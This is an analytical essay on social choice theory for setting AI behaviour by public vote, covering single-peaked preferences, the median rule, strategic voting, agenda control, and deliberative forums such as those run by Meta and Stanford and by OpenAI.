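The best evidence on whether people sort options into acceptable and unacceptable comes from elections. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *Dichotomous Preferences*, analysed graded ratings of parties and candidates, including those of more than 200,000 respondents across 172 elections. For 50–65% of respondents, two clusters described the ratings better than three or more did. Three smaller datasets also recorded which candidates people approved of. In these, the ratings of 50–70% of respondents varied less within the approved and rejected groups than between them. Between 10% and 30%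 rated some rejected candidate at least as highly as one they approved of, though many of these cases were ties.

Barbaro and Kurella conclude that dichotomous preferences are an acceptable approximation, but expect few people to have them in the strict form that the proofs need. Somebody who rates two acceptable parties 8 and 9 out of 10 and the rest near 0 counts as dichotomous in the looser sense, but still has a reason to vote for only the one rated 9. Barbaro and Kurella also point out that people with graded views must choose where to draw the line. A voter who rates six candidates 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 could honestly approve of either the top one or the top three.

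People's views about whether an AI's answer is dangerous could be closer to two-valued than their views about parties. Their views about tone or length are probably further from two-valued, because people can easily prefer one acceptable answer to another. RLHF annotators can often pick the better of two acceptable responses, but this is only weak evidence of a preference, since annotators who have to choose will give an answer even when indifferent.

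Small departures from indifference create only small incentives to lie. If Ben valued a at 9.5 instead of 7, dropping it from his approval ballot would gain him 0.25 in a close race between a and b but lose him 4.75 in a close race between a and refusal. He would benefit from lying only if he thought the first close race was more than 19 times as likely as the second.

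## Whether disagreement about AI behaviour is single-peaked

The median rule and its relatives are strategyproof only if people's preferences are single-peaked on a line that everyone shares. Surveys can test whether views about AI behaviour meet this condition, but researchers can easily mistake low-dimensional disagreement for single-peaked preferences. People's disagreements could have only a few dimensions, or even just one, without their rankings being single-peaked.

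### Few dimensions, one dimension and one peak

Suppose people disagree about how much medical detail an assistant should give, on a scale from 0 to 4, and how warmly it should write, on a scale from 0 to 3. A developer has built a terse version at (0, 0), a thorough version at (4, 0) and a friendly version at (2, 3). Each person prefers versions closer, in straight-line distance, to their favourite combination.

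| Person | Favourite | Distance to terse | Distance to thorough | Distance to friendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Ben | (4, 1) | 4.1 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Cara | (1, 2) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

Ann, Ben and Cara each have a single best point and agree about where the three versions lie. But Ann and Cara prefer terse to thorough, Ann and Ben prefer thorough to friendly, and Ben and Cara prefer friendly to terse, so majority preferences form a cycle. The point (2, 0.83) is equally far from all three versions, and people whose favourite points are close to it can rank the versions in any of the six orders. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem therefore applies, so two dimensions are enough to lose the guarantee of strategyproofness. The developer could restore it by building a version for every combination of positions on the two scales and taking the median on each scale,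 but only if people's preferences are separable.

Some preferences that don't fit a line still allow a strategyproof rule. Escoffier, Spanjaard and Tydrichová (2020), in *Recognizing Single-Peaked Preferences on an Arbitrary Graph*, review the case where the options form a network, and a ranking counts as single-peaked if a person's top two, top three and so on are always connected. If the network is a tree, for example with a neutral answer in the middle and each tradition's answer on its own branch, an odd number of people always have a Condorcet winner, and picking it is strategyproof. If the network is a circle, any pattern of majority preferences can occur. With three options on a circle, each is next to both others, so every ranking counts as single-peaked.

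People may also disagree along only one dimension and still not have single-peaked rankings. Suppose an assistant can give a grieving user a religious answer, a secular answer, or one of two balanced answers, one well written and the other clumsy. Ann ranks them religious, well written, clumsy, secular. Ben ranks them secular, well written, clumsy, religious. They disagree only about religion, but no ordering of the answers on a line makes both rankings single-peaked. The religious and secular answers would have to go at the two ends, because each is someone's last choice. If the clumsy answer were next to the religious one, Ann would have to prefer it to the well-written one, and if it were next to the secular one, Ben would have to, but both prefer the well-written answer. Quality acts as a second dimension even though nobody disagrees about it. This is a serious problem for studies of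 AI, because two responses to the same prompt nearly always differ in quality.

### Measuring how far people fit a line

In a large population, somebody's ranking won't fit, so it is more useful to measure how many people's rankings do. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) uses a measure that Richard Niemi suggested in 1969. This measure, *proximity to single-peakedness* (S), is the largest share of people whose rankings are all single-peaked on the same ordering of the options. A researcher finds S by calculating the share who fit each possible ordering and taking the highest.

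With three options, a ranking fits a line unless it puts the middle option last. The best line therefore has in the middle the option that the fewest people rank last, and S is 1 minus the share who rank it last. If 50% of people rank refusing last, 35% rank answering in full last, and 15% rank answering with a warning last, then answering with a warning goes in the middle and S is 0.85.

S can't be close to zero when there are few options. Any line of k options fits 2^(k−1) of the k! possible rankings and, by symmetry, any ranking fits 2^(k−1) of the k! possible lines. So whatever people's preferences are, the share who fit a line averages 2^(k−1)/k! across all the lines, and the best line must do at least as well. This minimum is 2/3 for three options, 1/3 for four, 2/15 for five and about 0.003% for the eleven settings of the medical scale. An S of 0.75 is therefore unimpressive with three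 options but fairly high with four. List and colleagues correct for this by calculating S's distance above the minimum as a fraction of the distance from the minimum to 1, which gives 0.25 in the first case and 0.63 in the second.

If a developer uses the median rule and chooses the best line, at least a share S of people have no reason to lie, because nobody whose ranking fits the chosen line can gain by lying. The rest can shift the outcome only by a limited amount. If S is 0.9 and everyone else lies in the same direction, the outcome moves at worst from the median of everyone's true favourites to the 40th or 60th percentile. If S is 0.63, it could fall anywhere from the 13th to the 87th percentile, so the rule guarantees very little.

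A high S makes majority cycles less likely but doesn't exclude them. Suppose that, of 100 people, 49 rank the options refuse, warn, answer in full; another 49 rank them warn, answer, refuse; and two rank them answer, refuse, warn. Only the last two don't fit the line refuse–warn–answer, so S is 0.98. Still, majorities prefer refusing to warning (51 to 49), warning to answering (98 to 2), and answering to refusing (51 to 49).

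### What discussion does to rankings

List and colleagues calculated S for nine deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, researchers interview a random sample of the public, bring its members together for a weekend, and then ask them the same questions again. During the weekend, participants read balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups and question panels of competing experts. The polls asked people to rank three to five options on thirteen issues. Texas electricity companies commissioned six of the polls, which covered energy policy. The other three covered the Australian head of state, the British monarchy, and an airport and the sharing of property taxes around New Haven, Connecticut.

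| Issues | Options | Floor of S | S before | S after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low salience: Texas electricity policies, New Haven taxes (mean of 7) | 4 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Moderate salience: goals for Texas electricity (mean of 3) | 4 or 5 | 0.33 or 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| High salience: New Haven airport | 3 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| High salience: Australian head of state | 3 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
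| High salience: British monarchy | 3 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

(The British figures are below the floor because some people were indifferent between options, and the floor assumes that nobody is.)

S rose by 0.101 on average. The mean rise was 0.141 on the low-salience issues, which had received little public attention, and 0.116 on the moderate-salience ones. S did not rise on the three high-salience issues (mean change −0.006). Participants' first choices became more scattered on nine of the thirteen issues, so the increases did not come from people agreeing more about what to do. Participants seem instead to have come closer to a shared view of what the choice was about, which List calls *meta-agreement*.

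The evidence that discussion caused the change is reasonably good. In New Haven, half the participants discussed the airport first and the other half discussed taxes first. On taxes, S rose largely or entirely while each group was discussing them. But part of the rise may reflect more careful answers. Someone who ranks four options at random fits any given line one time in three, so careless answers lower S towards its minimum. A weekend of discussion probably leads people to take the questions more seriously.

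List and colleagues suggest that people had already thought about the salient issues, so a weekend of discussion had less effect. This explanation is less convincing after the correction for the floor, because the three salient issues started only about a quarter of the way from the floor to 1, hardly further than the low-salience ones. The split by knowledge is more informative. On the salient issues, S rose by 0.08 among participants who did well on a factual test at the end and fell by 0.11 among those who did badly.

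The Australian poll suggests how this can happen. Before the discussion, the line that fitted most people had a directly elected president in the middle, with a president appointed by parliament on one side and the Queen on the other. Afterwards, the best-fitting line had the appointed president in the middle. Many less knowledgeable people still thought in terms of the old line, so they did not fit the new one. The Condorcet winner also changed, from the elected president to the appointed one. The median rule needs a fixed line before anyone reports a peak, so a developer who drew up the line before a public discussion could find that it no longer fitted afterwards.

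Even after deliberation, S was above 0.8 on only two of the thirteen issues, the New Haven airport and tax sharing. These were also the issues whose options List and colleagues thought had the most natural order. The tax options ran from full local control through voluntary agreements and state incentives to state requirements. Different moral outlooks for an assistant have no such order, but a scale of how readily it answers medical questions does, which is a reason for some optimism that preferences on that scale will be single-peaked.

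Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, challenged the usual account by simulating people who revise their preferences rationally. Deliberation tended to bring the simulated preferences closer to being *single-plateaued*, a looser condition that lets people have several equally good options at the top. Rafiee Rad and Roy argue that the explanation through meta-agreement doesn't carry over to this condition, which is the one that matters once people can express indifference. When the simulated participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, deliberation tended to create cycles instead of removing them. These simulations don't invalidate what List and colleagues measured in real polls, but those polls had trained moderators, balanced materials and random samples. An open online consultation about AI that attracted committed partisans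 might be closer to the biased case.

### Collections of real elections

Exact single-peakedness is very rare in real data. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, Boehmer and Schaar (2023) drew 6,000 standardised elections, each with 15 candidates and 30 voters, from 7,582 sets of rankings they had collected. Only 1.3% were single-peaked, and all but two of these came from weekly rankings of fighters, which barely change from one week to the next. A typical election became single-peaked only after removing about 23 of its 30 voters, which corresponds to an S of about 0.23.

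But most of these "voters" are weeks of a season, laps of a race, or indicators of how pleasant a city is to live in, rather than people, and there is no reason to expect them to share a line. Boehmer and Schaar also cite studies of human rankings, which also found little single-peakedness. Of the elections with three or four candidates built from people's ratings of films on Netflix, 0.03% were single-peaked. In two large sets of ballots connected with the 2002 Irish general election, each with nine candidates and more than 10,000 voters, at least 95% of voters would have to be removed for the rest to fit one line, so S was below 0.05.

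These figures are better evidence about films and Irish politicians than about AI policy. There is little reason to expect people to rank films by their distance from a favourite. The number of options also matters, because with nine the floor is 0.07% and many possible rankings do not fit. An organiser who offers a few policies in an obvious order is likely to get a much higher S than one who asks people to rank fifteen unrelated responses.

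### How often majorities run in a circle

If people's rankings were random, majority cycles would be fairly common. Three people ranking three options at random produce a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or one time in 18. In a very large group the chance is about 9%, and the chance that no option beats all the others rises to about 18% with four options and 25% with five.

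A language model can give an enormous number of responses to one prompt. In the model used by Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, each response has a weight, and each person ranks the responses by drawing them one at a time with probability proportional to weight. Equal weights give random rankings. For any fixed number of annotators from three upwards, as the number of responses grows, the probability of a cycle somewhere among the responses approaches one and the probability of a Condorcet winner approaches zero. With three annotators, a hundredfold increase in the number of responses makes a Condorcet winner roughly ten times less likely.

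This is a plausible worry about RLHF, where a few annotators may judge many responses, but it applies poorly to a public vote on a few policies. In the same model, of any two options, each person is more likely to rank the one with the greater weight higher. With a fixed list of options and enough voters, majorities will therefore almost certainly follow the order of the weights, without cycles.

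Real votes also contain fewer cycles than random rankings would. According to *BallotRank* (2026), all but two of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States had a Condorcet winner. So did 73.6% of 22,309 polls on a free online voting service. These polls vary greatly in size, and a missing winner can mean a tie, which is common in small groups, instead of a cycle. Boehmer and Schaar found a Condorcet winner in 86% of their elections. In the deliberative polls, all thirteen issues had one before and after the discussion, including a Texas issue on which S was only 0.24.

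So a developer can't infer from the absence of cycles that preferences are single-peaked. A majority rule also isn't strategyproof just because cycles are rare, since people can create a cycle by lying. Suppose five people rank three policies as in the table, and the organiser picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and uses the Borda count otherwise.

| Person | True ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | refuse, warn, answer |
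| 3 | warn, answer, refuse |
| 4 | warn, refuse, answer |
| 5 | answer, refuse, warn |

When everyone reports honestly, refusing wins because it beats each of the other policies by three votes to two. Person 4 would rather have warnings. If she reports the same ranking as person 3, answering in full beats refusing by three to two, while refusing still beats warning and warning still beats answering in full. There is now no Condorcet winner, so the organiser uses the Borda count, which gives warning 6 points, refusing 5 and answering in full 4. Person 4 gets her favourite by creating a cycle that was not in the honest rankings.

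### What surveys about AI have found

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how people differ over AI responses. Most of the researchers work at Meta. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts in their own language and, for each, picked the response they preferred out of four. One response was the default answer of a Llama model. The researchers prepared the other three so that two took opposite sides on some value and the third was balanced.

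Most of the prompts varied one of two value dimensions from Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel's work on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from a concern for security and survival to a concern for self-expression. In every country, people's average scores clustered around the balanced position, but substantial numbers of people fell into each of the four quadrants. The researchers also gave the prompts to 21 language models, and nearly all of the models' English answers fell into the secular, self-expressive quadrant. Those answers matched only 41% of people's scores.

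If people's positions on the two values are largely independent, a single line can't represent their disagreement. The study can't show whether one line is enough, because Zhang and colleagues chose the two dimensions in advance instead of finding them in the answers. They also acknowledge that the two don't cover all the ways in which values vary. Some of the spread in scores must also be noise. If the prompts were divided evenly, each person's score on one value is based on about seven choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, someone who picked at random among the three prepared responses would score at least 0.15 away from the balanced 0.5 about a third of the time.

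The study also does not provide a value for S, because people named only their favourite response. Anyone who picked the balanced response fits the line with that response in the middle, but someone who picked the religious response fits only if they would rank the balanced one second.

*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) seems at first to offer evidence that people's preferences about AI have few dimensions. The researchers took 18,319 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers, and had GPT-4o suggest why each person had chosen as they did. Of the 4,469 distinct reasons it gave, more than 89% fell into 21 broad categories. As a check, 50 outside raters looked at some of the comparisons and picked the most likely reasons from a list. The raters chose "other" only 8.35% of the time,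 so the researchers conclude that the categories cover over 90% of real preferences.

The people who made the choices never stated their reasons, so these are guesses, though the outside raters found them plausible. Most of the twenty-one categories are probably not separate dimensions of disagreement; if they were, there would be far too many for a single line. The most common categories were clarity (48% of comparisons), thoroughness (39%) and accuracy (29%). Hardly anyone wants an unclear or inaccurate answer, so clarity and accuracy are more like the quality of writing in the example about grief. People do disagree about thoroughness and conciseness (15%), but these could be opposite ends of one scale of length. The categories describe what makes one answer better than another, but don't show how many dimensions people differ on.

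*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) points the other way. It used language models to find named dimensions on which options differ, and measured how much of the variation in the options' numerical representations these dimensions explained. Ten to fifteen dimensions explained about 14–17% of the variation among moral dilemmas, films and wines, but fifteen explained only 6% among responses from language models. The best fifteen directions a computer could choose for those responses, whether or not they meant anything to a person, would have explained about 43%. So AI responses differ in a great many ways. Many of these differences may interest no one, however, and the result is again about variation among options, not among people.

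People's moral choices seem to contain more than one coherent outlook. In the Moral Machine experiment, people around the world decided whom a runaway self-driving car should sacrifice. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) compares these choices with those of several language models, using a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that allows several sets of scores instead of one. One component, with a weight of 59%, favoured children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. Another, with 26%, favoured law-abiding and high-status people, such as doctors and executives, over children and pregnant women. The remaining 15% followed neither pattern.

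These are shares of comparisons, not of people, since one person may follow different outlooks in different dilemmas. If they were shares of people, each with a fixed ranking, S would be at least 0.85 with three options. Any two rankings of three options fit some line, because at least one option comes last in neither and can go in the middle. With four or more options, two rankings may not fit one line, as the grief example shows. The analysis covered 50 kinds of person who might be in the car's path, so the two main outlooks are unlikely to fit one line. Chawla and colleagues did not test for single-peakedness.

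*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It treats measures such as accuracy, response time and output length as voters, and language models as the options they rank. The study tried 3,486 combinations of models and measures on an exam with 57 subjects. In 1,426 combinations, or 41%, the rankings were single-peaked in every subject. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because each combination had only three to six voters, and even three random rankings of three options are single-peaked for some ordering of the options seven times in nine. A search among sets of three measures found a majority cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. In formal logic, for example, a majority of the measures ranked GPT-4 above Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 above GPT-4.

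### The survey that is missing

No one seems to have published a measurement of S for people's rankings of AI behaviour, but two projects nearly have the data for one.

In PRISM-X, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four models at once, on four kinds of topic, and rank the models. They have released the data, so anyone could calculate S for the four models, but the result would be hard to interpret because each person had different conversations and so ranked different answers. People also preferred longer answers, and a shared preference for length could stop rankings from being single-peaked, just as a shared preference for good writing could.

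The other project is a series of forums about AI that Meta has run with Stanford University. In October 2024, nearly 900 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey deliberated about how proactive and personalised AI agents should be, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). Another 1,033 people answered the surveys before and after the deliberation but did not take part in it. This design is well suited to repeating List and colleagues' work with questions about AI, but only if participants ranked at least three options on some issue. The lab's summary mentions trade-offs over consent, transparency and human-like behaviour, but no rankings.

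The cheapest survey to measure S would repeat the study by Zhang and colleagues and also ask people which of the three prepared responses they like least. With 15,000 people each seeing 20 of 60 prompts, about 5,000 would answer for each prompt, or 1,000 per country. An S of 0.8 in one country would then have a standard error of about 0.013, small enough to distinguish it easily from the floor of 0.67.

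A fuller version would ask about policies, since a public vote would probably be about policies, not single responses. For drug doses, the options could be to refuse, give general information, give the range on the packet, give a dose with a warning, and give a dose without one. People would see sample answers for each policy, all written equally well so that differences in quality didn't add a second dimension. They would rank all five policies, with ties allowed. The floor is 0.13, which leaves plenty of room for either a good or a bad result.

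The researchers would have to fix the line in advance, or find the best line with half of the sample and test it on the other half. Otherwise they would pick whichever line happened to fit their data, and so overestimate S.

They would also need to ask the same people again some time later, to separate real misfits from careless answers. Kirk and colleagues compared people's rankings of the four models with the scores they gave in the same session. The two differed on roughly one pair of models in five, and on which model was best 31% of the time. Noise on this scale makes S hard to interpret. With four options, S would be 0.8 if 30% of people answered at random and everyone else fitted the line perfectly. It would also be 0.8 if all the answers were careful and 20% of people really had two peaks, but only in this second case would a fifth of the population have preferences that could make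 lying worthwhile under the median rule.

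## Who chooses the dimension people vote on

Someone has to arrange the policies along a line before people can vote on them. That person can decide the result even when no participant has a reason to lie.

### Three questions and three results

Suppose a developer has to set, on scales from 0 to 10, how readily an assistant answers medical questions and how readily it gives political opinions. The participants form three equally large groups. With the medical setting first, the cautious group wants (0, 0), the health group wants (10, 4) and the politics group wants (4, 10). Everyone prefers policies that are closer to their favourite in straight-line distance.

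To use the median rule, the developer needs a single line of options. The developer could ask people about medical answers and keep the political opinions setting at 0, or do the reverse. It could also ask how open the assistant should be in general, and raise both settings together.

| Question | Peaks of the cautious, health and politics groups | Outcome | Distance from each group's favourite |
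|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 0, 10, 4 | (4, 0) | 4.0, 7.2, 10.0 |
| Political opinions | 0, 4, 10 | (0, 4) | 4.0, 10.0, 7.2 |
| General openness | 0, 7, 7 | (7, 7) | 9.9, 4.2, 4.2 |

Along any straight line, the distance to a person's favourite point falls until the point on the line closest to it, then rises. Everyone's preferences are therefore single-peaked on all three lines, so the median rule is strategyproof and all three groups can answer honestly whichever question the developer asks. The groups' views and the voting rule stay the same, and only the developer's choice of question changes.

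By Black's theorem, each of these medians beats every other option on its own line, but each loses to some policy off that line. The cautious and health groups both prefer (6, 4) to (7, 7). The cautious and politics groups prefer (4, 4) to (6, 4), and the health and politics groups prefer (7, 7) to (4, 4), which completes a cycle.

A *median line* has no more than half the people's favourites on either side. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) state in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* that a policy is unbeaten only if every median line passes through it. Here the three sides of the triangle between the groups' favourites are all median lines, and no point lies on all three.

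### How much the question can decide

If the number of people is odd, the writer of the question can get any policy. The writer draws a line through the target policy and turns it half a circle around the target, which swaps its two sides. If one side had a majority at the start, the other has it at the end, so at some angle neither side has a majority and the line is a median line. The writer then places the options along a second line, through the target and at right angles to the median line. People on either side of the median line have their peaks on that same side of the target, so the target is the median.

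A developer who wants (9, 9), for example, could announce that the assistant will be very open and ask only which way it should lean, with (10, 8), (9, 9) and (8, 10) as the options. The health group picks (10, 8) and the politics group picks (8, 10). The cautious group, which wanted 0 on both settings, casts the deciding vote for (9, 9) because that option is slightly closer to what it wanted than the other two. All three groups would have preferred (7, 7) to (9, 9).

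To determine the result on purpose, the writer has to know roughly what people want, which a pilot survey would reveal. A writer who doesn't know this still determines the result, but unintentionally.

### Agendas, institutions and defaults

Political scientists first studied this power in ordinary majority voting. In the cycle above, if an organiser puts two policies to a vote and then puts the winner against the third, the policy introduced last wins. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other when policies vary on two or more dimensions, people prefer policies closer to their ideal, and no policy is unbeaten. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to much more general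 preferences.

Feld and colleagues show that steering votes to an extreme result is harder in practice than it sounds. They use the *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches every median line. In the example, its centre is near (5, 5) and its radius is 2.8. A single majority vote can increase the policy's distance from the centre by at most twice the radius, so when the yolk is small, reaching an extreme result takes a long and odd-looking series of votes. People who know the whole agenda in advance can also vote strategically to prevent that result.

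Neither limit protects people from someone who chooses the single line they vote on, because that person needs only one round of voting, however small the yolk is. Under the median rule, an honest answer is already the best one participants can give, so they can't resist a bad question by voting strategically, only by refusing to take part.

Shepsle (1979) answered McKelvey in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* by considering votes on one dimension at a time. Legislatures do something like this when they give each committee its own subject and limit the amendments others may propose. Shepsle called the stable result a *structure-induced equilibrium*. In the example, separate votes on the two settings give (4, 4). A majority prefers (7, 7), but nobody can propose it because it changes both settings at once.

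This stability depends on how the organiser divides up the issues. Suppose people vote instead on the average of the two settings and on the difference between them. The averages are 0, 7 and 7 and the differences are 0, 6 and −6, so the medians are 7 and 0 and the outcome is (7, 7). Both ways of voting are strategyproof for people who care about straight-line distance. Feld and Grofman call the set of all outcomes that different divisions can produce the *Schattschneider set*, after a political scientist who stressed the power of defining the alternatives.

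An organiser has less power when choosing how to split a decision into separate issues than when choosing a single line of options to vote on. If the two votes cover both settings and their axes are at right angles, the outcome is the point where two median lines cross, which is at most about 1.4 times the yolk's radius from its centre. If preferences aren't separable, the order of the votes can also matter. *Majority Voting in Multidimensional Policy Spaces* (De Donder, Le Breton and Peluso, 2010) compares voting on issues in a fixed sequence with voting on them all at once.

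The political scientist William Riker studied people who win by changing what a debate is about, a skill he called *heresthetic*. He argued in *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making* (1984) that once people judge a decision by several standards, there is almost certainly no outcome that a majority prefers to all others. This gives the losing side a chance to win by changing which standard is under debate. In the example, suppose the debate is about medical answers and the policy is heading for (4, 0). The health group could argue that the real issue is how open the assistant should be. The politics group would agree, because both groups prefer (7, 7) to (4, 0).

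Riker also objected in 1980 that institutions can't settle the matter, because people who foresee a procedure's results will fight over the procedure. If the three groups voted on which question to ask, and the options led to (4, 4), (6, 4) and (7, 7), majority preferences would form the same cycle as before.

An organiser can have considerable power even when people have agreed on one dimension. In 1978 Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed a setter who makes one proposal, which voters can only accept or reject in favour of the status quo. On the medical scale used earlier, the peaks are 1, 3, 4, 8 and 9. If people dislike equal distances equally in either direction, a setter who wants 10 needs the vote of the person at 4. If the current policy is 0, the setter can propose 7, because 7 is 3 steps from that person's peak and 0 is 4 steps away. If the current policy is 2, the highest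 proposal that passes is 5, and if it is 4, none does. A yes-or-no vote is strategyproof, but a bad default lets the setter get 7 instead of the median, 4. A company that asks its users to approve a new policy has the same advantage, which is greater if most of them dislike the old policy.

The ends of a scale matter less under the median rule. With the same five peaks, cutting the scale off at 6 leaves the median at 4, because the people who want more than 6 report 6. Starting the scale at 5 raises the outcome to 5. The ends matter more when the rule adds evenly spaced phantom voters. If the developer raised the top of the scale from 10 to 20, the phantoms would spread out to match and the outcome would rise from 4 to 8, though nobody's views had changed.

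### Can participants supply the dimension themselves?

The political theorist John Dryzek and the philosopher Christian List argued in 2003 that discussion can produce meta-agreement, in which the participants arrive at a shared dimension themselves. In the three steps that List and colleagues describe, people first agree on one issue at stake, then place the options in the same order on it, and finally form single-peaked preferences over them. In a discussion of energy, they might decide that the issue is cost against cleanliness, and learn that coal is cheap and dirty, wind is clean and expensive, and gas is in between.

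If discussion led people to agree on a dimension, the participants would choose it themselves. The evidence that it does is modest, since a weekend of discussion raised proximity to single-peakedness by only about 0.1 on average. List and colleagues also point out that preferences can become more single-peaked without any meta-agreement, when people copy the rankings of political elites they identify with. In a consultation on AI, people might copy the outlook of a company or a campaign group, and the dimension would then come from outside the discussion. Proximity to single-peakedness rose among better-informed participants on the salient issues, which is some evidence against mere copying.

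Valeria Ottonelli and Daniele Porello argue in *On the Elusive Notion of Meta-Agreement* (2013) that meta-agreement, once all its conditions are explicit, is much more demanding than it seems and leaves little room for pluralism. The three groups show why this objection is serious. To agree that the issue is general openness, the health and politics groups would have to stop caring about the difference between medical answers and political opinions. Both groups peak at 7 on that line, so the question hides their disagreement. People with different values often disagree about which considerations are relevant at all, and meta-agreement requires them to settle this first.

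The objection is less damaging for narrow questions. People can easily agree that a spending limit for an AI agent is about money. They are much less likely to agree on one dimension for a whole set of values.

### Who wrote the questions in practice

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, the agenda consisted of 38 policy proposals, and an advisory committee vetted the briefing materials. The online magazine Democracy Technologies reported that Meta's generative AI and governance teams chose the topics together with Stanford. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, wrote educational materials for the participants. In small groups, participants wrote questions for the expert panels, but the proposals they rated had been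 written beforehand.

The results show how much depends on which proposals are on the list. The forum asked in three ways whether chatbots should be humanlike.

| Share in favour after deliberation | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As humanlike as possible, even if the user is not informed | 24% | 15% | 19% | 19% |
| Humanlike (no condition) | 48% | 40% | 54% | 43% |
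| As humanlike as possible, if the user is informed | 63% | 58% | 62% | 52% |

These are different policies, so people weren't being inconsistent. But asking only the first question would have shown strong opposition to humanlike chatbots in every country, and asking only the third would have shown majority support. The organisers deserve credit for asking all three.

Another question asked how often a chatbot should remind users that it is a bot. The options were at every response, periodically (for example, every few questions), once at registration, and never. No option won a majority. In the United States, registration was the most popular, with 39%. But the options can be ordered by frequency, and 56% wanted reminders at least periodically, so the median was periodic reminders. In Germany the median was registration, with 47% wanting something more frequent. The list had no option for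 a reminder at the start of each conversation. If it had, and 3% of German participants had chosen it instead of registration, it would have become the median.

A third question, about using a chatbot to help with relationships with other people, used a scale that left out one side of the debate. One end allowed this even if the other person didn't know, and the other end allowed it only if they did. About a fifth of participants in each country opposed even the second version, so their favourite policy was probably not on the scale. Between 63% and 71% placed themselves towards the second end, but only 52–62% supported that proposal when asked about it by itself. Some of the difference may come from opponents choosing the end they disliked less.

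Later forums had more sponsors. In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents in a forum that involved Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, outside groups and academics vetted the briefing materials. The lab's earlier announcement, *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, presented the questions as ones the industry was already considering. Having six sponsors makes it harder for one firm to slant the agenda, but a question that none of them wants to ask could still be left out.

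OpenAI gave participants somewhat more room. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries looked at conversations related to the Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI chose the prompts and generated four answers to each, three of them meant to cover different realistic opinions. Participants ranked the four, explained their choices and scored criteria that OpenAI had written. They could also write criteria of their own, but they couldn't add a fifth answer. (OpenAI has published the data, so anyone could calculate proximity to single-peakedness for prompts that enough people ranked.)

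People's rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model applying the existing Spec. This figure depends on which four answers people were given to rank. If OpenAI had left out an answer that many people would have ranked first, agreement could be high even though many of them were dissatisfied. OpenAI acknowledges that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback. It also notes that people judged behaviours in isolation, for example judging erotica without considering children's safety. This is close to fixing one setting while asking about another.

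OpenAI also controlled the last step. A researcher or a reasoning model turned the rankings into proposed changes, and internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. OpenAI didn't check the final proposals with the participants. The reviewers had reasons, such as the risk of mass manipulation, that participants ranking single answers couldn't have weighed. Still, a strategyproof rule at the ranking stage would have protected very little, because most of the discretion came before and after that stage.

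### Safeguards

The most direct safeguard is to let participants add options. In the example, the cautious group or the health group would propose (6, 4) as an alternative to (7, 7). But the options would then no longer lie on one line, and the groups' rankings of (4, 4), (6, 4) and (7, 7) already form a cycle. With three or more options and no restriction on rankings, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again. So a developer probably can't both let people propose options freely and guarantee that no one gains by misreporting their ranking.

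Another option is to let people vote on every setting, instead of on one line with the others fixed. This limits the organiser's influence to the size of the yolk, which tends to be small in a large population whose views are spread fairly evenly. The method needs separable preferences, and somebody still has to decide what counts as a setting.

A final majority vote between the proposed policy and the current one would stop the worst abuses. If the current policy were (6, 4), the cautious and health groups would vote down (9, 9). But the final vote gives people a reason to lie in the first vote. Suppose the first vote is on general openness, with the same current policy. With honest answers the median is (7, 7), which loses the final vote. If the politics group reports 5 instead of 7, the median becomes (5, 5), which beats (6, 4) with the votes of the cautious and politics groups. The politics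 group ends up 5.1 from its favourite instead of 6.3.

A developer could also hand the agenda to somebody else. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. This would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but the assembly would still need staff, experts and a first draft of its agenda. Discussion seems to be a smaller worry. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions*, studied 21 deliberative polls and found that the small groups did not routinely push people towards uniform or extreme views, or towards the views of their more advantaged members. These findings are reassuring about the discussions, but the organisers had written the proposals beforehand.

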